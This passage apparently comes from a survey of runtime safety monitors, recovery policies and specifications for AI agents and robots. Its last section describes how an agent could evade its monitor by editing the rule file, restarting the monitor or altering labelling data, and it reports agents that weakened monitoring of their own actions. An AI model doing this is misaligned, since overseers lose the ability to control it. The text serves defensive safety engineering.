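The quality of the rules is the best-supported explanation for the remaining difference. In an audit by Reddy and colleagues, the cancellation gate refused 161 calls, all correctly, and was the only gate whose removal lowered success. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were correct. In the verifier study, a small language model judged each call from a prompt, with no program to look up the facts, and its instructions allowed the most common violation. No experiment has swapped the two kinds of check while keeping the model and tasks the same, so this explanation remains an inference.

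The gain also depends on how often agents attempt harmful changes. The gates blocked at least one action in 83 of GPT-4o-mini's 250 runs. Without a guard, the Qwen models made forbidden changes in only 28 of 1,390 runs, which left little for a guard to improve. Agent-C's gains were also small, at about five more safely completed tasks per model.

### A monitor trained together with its recovery policy

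For a moving machine, a refusal with a good explanation may come too late. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a monitor together with a recovery policy, which chooses the actions that replace unsafe ones. Their system, ReGuard, uses ideas from control theory. Let ℓ(*s*) be the distance from state *s* to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for failure. The value of a starting state is

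*V* = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(*s*)).

The value *V* is the smallest safety margin the agent reaches when it does everything it can to stay safe. If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard estimates this value for each proposed action, assuming the recovery policy takes over afterwards. It allows the action if the estimate is positive and otherwise uses the recovery policy's action.

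A simulated car shows why the monitor has to look more than one step ahead. The car drives at a constant 10 metres per second, cannot stop, and has a turning radius of 12 metres. Each steering decision lasts half a second, or 5 metres. Suppose the car is heading for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres, and the obstacle's edge is 10 metres away. If the car turns now, it clears the obstacle by about 1.3 metres. If it drives straight for one more step, it will be 5 metres from the edge and unable to avoid a crash, because it has to start turning at least 8.4 metres before the edge. A monitor that checks only whether the next step causes a collision would allow the car to drive straight.

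ReGuard is a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned by trial and error in simulators. It receives only a text description of the situation. Its recovery policy, driving the car alone, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A version given the car's exact state succeeded in 85.2%. When ReGuard guarded other language models that drove the car, it raised their success rate more than the alternatives did.

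One alternative was a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, as if the car could stop instantly. Pairing it with a separately trained recovery policy helped little, because the monitor often intervened too late for the car to recover.

Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard on two less direct tasks. In a simulated online shop, the agent could remove up to five items before checkout to get the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight shopping carts, the same as GPT-4o. In the other task, ReGuard advised a driver played by a language model. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver who listened only to urgent advice. For the driving tests, the researchers put the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt,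 so the results measure only how well it persuaded the driver.

ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and its monitor identified only 56% of the driving actions after which the recovery policy would fail. Training the monitor and the recovery policy together improves their timing, but engineers would still have to establish when the recovery policy works.

### What a backup must satisfy

A safety claim that relies on a backup needs four conditions:

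- From some set of states, the backup can follow the rule for as long as necessary, despite any disturbance the engineers have allowed for.
- When the backup takes over, the system is in that set or has a tested way back to it.
- The backup still works when the main controller or a sensor has failed.
- The system switches early enough, allowing for the time needed to detect the problem and take control.

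A backup action may be safe from only a small set of states. Abate and colleagues used a model car that had to pass a clock tower fast enough. Its backup was to brake to a stop before the tower, and they used it only when the car's speed was at most 1.66 − 0.69*x*, where *x* is the distance from the start. At 1.5 metres, the limit is about 0.6 metres per second. If a faster car braked, it might fail to stop in time and roll past the tower too slowly, which is the violation the backup was meant to prevent.

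On a motorway, the set of safe states also depends on the road. A backup that pulls onto the hard shoulder doesn't work on a stretch without one. If no other backup works there, the check has to intervene before the car enters that stretch, perhaps kilometres before anything goes wrong. A robot arm's backup needs a clear surface within reach, so the check has to block any movement that would leave the arm without one.

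The backup must also take over when the check fails. If one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the software allows the call, whereas LeanGuard refuses a call when it lacks the data it needs. Refusing is usually the safer default for a database, but a car must switch to the backup if the check returns no verdict, because the last command may soon become dangerous.

A safe backup may still leave the task unfinished. This happened when filters moved robot arms into positions unfamiliar to their models. Abate and colleagues' algorithm leaves the backup in control permanently, but they note that the main controller could resume once the system is back in the safe region.

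Undoing a database change is a reliable backup only until somebody acts on the change. If an agent enters the wrong address for an order, the shop can correct the record at any time, but once the warehouse has shipped the parcel, the correction won't stop it from going to the wrong place. The check therefore has to happen before the warehouse can read the new address.

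## What the checks miss when the specification is incomplete

A backup takes over only after the check rejects an action. If no rule covers a harmful action, the check approves it and the backup never starts.

A specification is incomplete if some harmful trace satisfies it. People decide which traces are harmful, and they often recognise one only after seeing it, so nobody can list all the harmful traces in advance and forbid them.

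Harm can also get past a check for other reasons. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot enters a ward without disinfecting:

- In a mistranslation, an engineer has written F *disinfected* instead of ¬*ward* W *disinfected*, so the robot may disinfect after its visit.
- With a false label, the formula is right, but the disinfection station reports a finished cycle when its tank is empty.
- With a wrong system model, the formula and labels are right, but the robot needs more room to brake than the engineers calculated and rolls through the door.

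In each case the hospital had thought of the hazard, and the rule it intended forbids what happened. The mistranslated formula is technically incomplete too, because a harmful trace satisfies it. Comparing the formula with the English rule can reveal the mistranslation, but it won't reveal a hazard that the English rule also omits.

The table gives an example of each way a rule can fall short even when the translation, labels and system model are right.

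| What is missing | Rule | Harmful trace that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard | Disinfect before entering a ward | The robot disinfects, then drives its steel frame up to an MRI scanner, and the magnet pulls it in |
| A proposition | Give each medicine only to the patient named on it | The robot gives the right patient insulin that has spoiled in the heat, because no proposition records temperature |
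| A context | Drive at no more than 1 metre per second in corridors | During an evacuation, the robot drives slowly against the crowd and blocks the way out |
| A deadline | Lock the medicine cabinet after opening it | The robot opens the cabinet at nine and locks it at noon, and a child takes tablets at ten |
| A true assumption about the environment | Drive at full speed in the service corridor, which only staff use | Building work sends visitors through the corridor, and the robot hits one |

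An engineer can add a deadline by changing the formula, but a new proposition needs a sensor or other data source. The assumption about the corridor can also become a proposition, so that the robot slows down when a visitor appears. The missing hazard is hardest to fix because nobody is looking for it. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) attributes many such gaps to the difference between language and physics. A decision can be correct as a sentence and still be unsafe because of the objects' shapes, their motion or the situation.

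### Water and acid with the same label

A better formula cannot close every gap in a specification. Suppose a robot brings cups to patients. One cup contains water and another contains acid, but the labelling step labels both *cup*. Both deliveries then produce the same sequence of labels, and the monitor's verdict depends only on that sequence, so it must either allow both, in which case a patient may drink acid, or refuse both, in which case no patient gets water.

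To prove this in general, let λ be the labelling step, which turns a sequence of real situations into a sequence of labels, and let M be the monitor. The verdict on a sequence σ is M(λ(σ)). If λ(σ) = λ(τ), then M(λ(σ)) = M(λ(τ)), even if σ is harmless and τ is harmful. This holds for any logic and any amount of memory or computing power. It also holds for a language model that judges the labels, and for a barrier function whose state includes the cup's position but not its contents. A monitor that decides randomly would refuse both cups with the same probability.

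The only remedy is to change what the monitor receives. The hospital could add a proposition *acid* and set it from a barcode or a chemical sensor. A camera might not be enough, since both liquids are clear. A past-time rule can also forbid serving the cup if the trace records that the robot filled it from the acid bottle, because the two sequences then differ before the delivery. This doesn't work if somebody else filled the cup while the robot was away.

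*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses "incompleteness" for a different limit. It proves that no finite formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant behaviour if behaviours can be arbitrarily complex. Such a verifier fails to approve some safe behaviour, whereas an incomplete specification causes a monitor to approve some harmful behaviour.

### Lists of forbidden and permitted actions

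An allow-list, such as AgentSpec's list of things that are allowed to get wet, permits only what is on it. It therefore stops actions that nobody considered, which a block-list would let through, but it may not remove the problem of missing hazards.

DNA synthesis is the best example in support of this conclusion. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposes a gatekeeper between an AI system and a synthesis machine. The machine would make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved, so if the AI system designed a pathogen that no biologist had imagined, the machine would not make it.

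An allow-list of actions is complete only if every sequence of permitted actions is harmless. With 20 permitted actions, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five. For example, a cleaning robot may be allowed to pour both bleach and an acidic descaler into buckets. Each action is safe alone, but doing both with the same bucket releases chlorine gas. The airline agent that upgraded a booking to make it eligible for cancellation also used only permitted calls. A temporal rule can forbid either combination, but only after somebody has thought of it, so such rules amount to a block-list of sequences.

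Context causes a similar problem. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, give the example of a robot told to pick up a chainsaw to cut a table leg. This may be right for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Engineers can attach a condition to each permitted action, but the condition can use only the available propositions, so "may serve a cup" on an allow-list still permits serving the acid.

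A short allow-list also makes a system less useful. Ammann describes an automatic check that would reject any DNA sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells, and concedes that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. A laboratory that designs new sequences every day, or a household robot that constantly encounters new objects, would need constant approvals.

Allow-lists work best where the permitted actions are few, don't interact and have the same effect everywhere. A fixed list of setpoints in a plant comes closer to meeting these conditions than a kitchen robot's skills do.

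### Looking for the rules nobody wrote

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, calls the commonsense constraints on a robot among people "innumerable". Engineers cannot write them all down, but they can search for missing ones in several ways.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, starts with the losses that must not happen and a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. When they ask about the timing of "lock the cabinet", they readily find the case where the cabinet stays open until noon. For "enter the room", they will think of the MRI scanner only if someone on the team knows the robot is magnetic.

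The ISO 21448 standard covers road-vehicle hazards that occur without a component failure, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then use analysis and testing to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. This process is well suited to finding false assumptions about the environment, but engineers can't determine from either method how many hazards they have missed.

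Accident reports describe hazards that few people would anticipate. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) draws on a US system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from the emergency departments of around 100 hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A team writing rules for a tidying robot might not have thought of a pill case left within a child's reach.

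The reports describe injuries in everyday life, so they contain little about hazards that only a robot creates, such as an arm that keeps pressing after it has trapped a hand. Jindal and colleagues point out that waiting for accidents with AI-controlled machines would yield little data and cause serious harm to people. They derived limits on payload, grip and movement from the kinds of hazard that industrial robot standards cover.

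Sermanet and colleagues generated both dangerous situations and rules to prevent them. Given an ordinary photograph from a home or office, a vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator makes it. The vision-language model then writes several contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad instructions. Software assembles the rules into a "constitution", a plain-English list that goes into the prompt of the model controlling the robot.

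With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time about whether an instruction was undesirable, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. The remaining 15.7% can include acceptable instructions that the model rejected, so it does not measure the share of hazards missed. Automatically amending the rules to add nuance raised agreement under one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%.

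The method also changes details of a situation to make a question harder. One question is whether to drive a lawnmower across a steep, slippery slope or up and down it. In the harder version, the mower has roll-over protection and good traction but also a known fault. Such variations can reveal that a rule doesn't cover some context, but not a hazard that the model never generates. The rules o1 wrote for AgentSpec had the same limitation.

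Sermanet and colleagues released their situations as a robot-safety benchmark called ASIMOV. Jindal and colleagues followed it with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a physical constraint. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all now old, identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The best models scored lower at judging how a proposed action would change the risk (74%) and how severe the injury would be after the action (66%). Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. When asked to point to objects in an image that a robot with certain limits could handle, models broke the stated constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on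 just 200 examples with step-by-step reasoning, a robotics model had a lower violation rate than any of the general models.

The 92.3% figure probably overstates how well the models would find missing rules. The test listed four possible injuries, so a model only had to recognise "poisoning" among them. An engineer looking for gaps needs a model that mentions poisoning without being given the options. The results still show where to look for them, because a model that recognises a danger in a description may miss it on camera.

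Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests the model that gives instructions to a robot's vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the abilities it covers:

- refusing tasks that break operating limits,
- triggering a protective stop after a hardware fault or when a person comes too close,
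- keeping impossible or unfamiliar tasks away from the vision-language-action model,
- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

These tests cover acting on danger as well as recognising it. But *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey from November, finds that tests of timely safety responses still lack end-to-end timing on real robots. This timing matters because a model's correct decision to stop can still come too late.

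A robot can also refuse a task because the task is unlike anything in its training, even if no rule forbids it. *OGAM* (2026) provides some evidence that such refusals would prevent harm. It tested OpenVLA, an older vision-language-action model, on 87 automatically generated instructions. A language model had classified 24 of them as feasible, but OpenVLA completed none. In 43 of the 87 runs, OpenVLA instead performed or visibly attempted a task from its training.

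In thirteen runs, the robot created hazards that nobody had asked for. It tipped over a wine bottle three times, and after the instruction "put the rack in the stove" it switched the stove on and left it on. A check on the wording of the instructions would have flagged almost nothing. Refusing every unfamiliar instruction would have prevented all 13 hazards without blocking any task the robot completed. With a more capable model, the same policy would also block useful work, and it would still miss the acid, because a cup of clear liquid looks familiar.

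### When the planner and the rule-writer miss the same hazard

Having a second model write the rules helps only to the extent that it catches hazards the planner misses. Suppose the planner misses 100 of 1,000 hazards, and the rule-writing model also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, about ten hazards get past both. If the same model does both jobs, 80 might get past both, even though the rule-writer's overall error rate is still 10%.

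Google DeepMind compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*. If the layers share a blind spot, every slice has a hole in the same place. The original RoboGuard risked this by using GPT-4o both to plan and to write rules.

The same problem can affect a test. Sermanet and colleagues used one process to generate both the constitution's rules and most of the test questions. If the models never generated a hazard, it would be missing from both the constitution and the test, so the omission would not lower the score. They also collected some situations by hand because generated data might have unforeseen biases. One involves choosing whether to place paper or a finger under an object.

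Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. Jindal and colleagues describe a robot whose gripper is a simple clamp. It must not lift an object at a point where the object's weight would twist it out of the clamp. When asked where to grip the object in the picture, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers. The researchers chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often the models fail together. But gripper constraints were also the largest source of violations for Claude Opus 4.1 and tied for the largest for GPT-5.

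Current systems can still miss hazards that their specifications omit. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real robot. Its system adds three gates to the planner, and with these gates four planners caused no harm on the real robot. But the planner and all three gates share one safety policy, so every layer could miss a hazard that the policy omits. Accident reports, physical sensors and people who know the building are more independent sources of rules than another model with the same policy.

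### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety of much more powerful AI systems on formal guarantees. Its architecture has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. As in runtime assurance, the guarantee is conditional on the model and the specification being correct.

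Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They use bridges as a comparison. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but a bridge's specification, which is to carry a known load in known weather, is much simpler than a household robot's.

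Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are difficult. They rank them from level 0, with no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as most of the traffic rules and airline policies in the systems described so far, are at level 3.

They also warn against proxies, which are measurable substitutes for something like harm. For example, a hospital might forbid its robot to touch patients. This rule normally keeps patients safe, but a planner searching for the fastest route could have the robot push a trolley into a patient without touching them. The better the planner is at finding plans, the more likely it is to find one that satisfies the proxy but still causes harm.

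One response to an incomplete specification is to use rules that are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. Another is to have AI systems criticise a specification and generate cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. People would then decide which verdict was right. Comparing them this way can expose a gap if at least one candidate covers the hazard.

A safety guarantee can account for uncertainty in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The bound doesn't include the chance that the specification omits a hazard, so the true probability of avoiding harm may be lower.

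Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. In his example, engineers used formal verification to show that the software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land successfully. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating the software risk would still leave a failure rate of roughly 40%.

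Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people, he writes, would require simulating it in a human body over years. In 2022, simulating a single minimal cell for 20 minutes was about the limit. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that such a check would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports formally verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

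Several replies narrow the claim. Martinez Suñe answers Dickson that the approach doesn't need a failure rate of zero, because a specification can limit the probability of harm. Ammann, one of the paper's authors, argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it never excludes something that could happen. For example, showing that none of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell would be enough to rule out infection, without simulating a body.

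That reply answers the demand for a full simulation, but it also shows how a specification can remain incomplete. Dickson names two ways a DNA sequence could cause harm. It could encode a virus, or somebody could insert it into a human cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In the second case, the sequence doesn't need a viral protein to enter the cell, so a harmful sequence could pass Ammann's check.

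Ammann also limits the approach to areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. These limits make the claim more plausible but narrower than in the original paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which lists household robots among its examples, with a specification that includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". A household robot's safety depends heavily on what individual people do, and nobody has turned that phrase into a complete formula.

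In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood areas when discussing whether guarantees are feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that the approach is important. He calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He also says that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless if its guarantee were real. This last objection is weak, because a conditional guarantee needs a monitor to detect when its conditions no longer hold, as in the Simplex architecture.

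His objection about scope is much stronger. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves a guarantee for the boundary through which an AI agent acts, whatever the agent's goals. The guarantee excludes properties such as honesty and freedom from manipulation, because a check at the boundary does not interpret what the agent writes. The paper also reports that a proof can succeed even if part of the safety condition never applies. In the hospital, this would happen with the rule "never serve acid" if no sensor ever set *acid* to true. The paper recommends testing separately that each safety condition can apply to at least one case.

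Ammann expected AI to make proofs much easier, and language models have since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This weakens the objection that proofs take too much labour, but it doesn't settle the dispute about specifications, because a proof can be correct even if it is about the wrong rules.

### Keeping the check beyond the agent's reach

A specification may not forbid changes to the check itself. Suppose a software agent is allowed to edit text files but not to delete customer records, and the monitor reads its rules from a text file. If the agent removes the rule about customer records and then deletes the records, both actions pass the check because each satisfies the rules in force at the time.

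The engineers could forbid the agent to edit the rule file, but the monitor can enforce this only on actions that pass through it. An agent that can access the computer without going through the monitor could restart it, lengthen its timeout or alter the data used for labelling. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own actions, which is evidence that a check must be placed where the agent cannot change it.

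*Containment Verification* lists routes that its proof covers only if they pass through the verified boundary. These include direct calls to Python code, files and network connections that the agent can reach by itself, and faults in the operating system or hardware. The computer's permissions have to close the ordinary routes. The monitor can run under a separate account or on a separate machine that the agent's tools cannot access. Only a person should be able to change the monitor's rules, and the labels should come from sources that the agent cannot write to.

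A robot also needs protection against a failure of all its software. A protective stop on a separate circuit can put the robot into its safe state even if the agent has gained control of the main computer. For an arm holding a heavy part, the same circuit has to apply the brakes when it cuts power to the motors.
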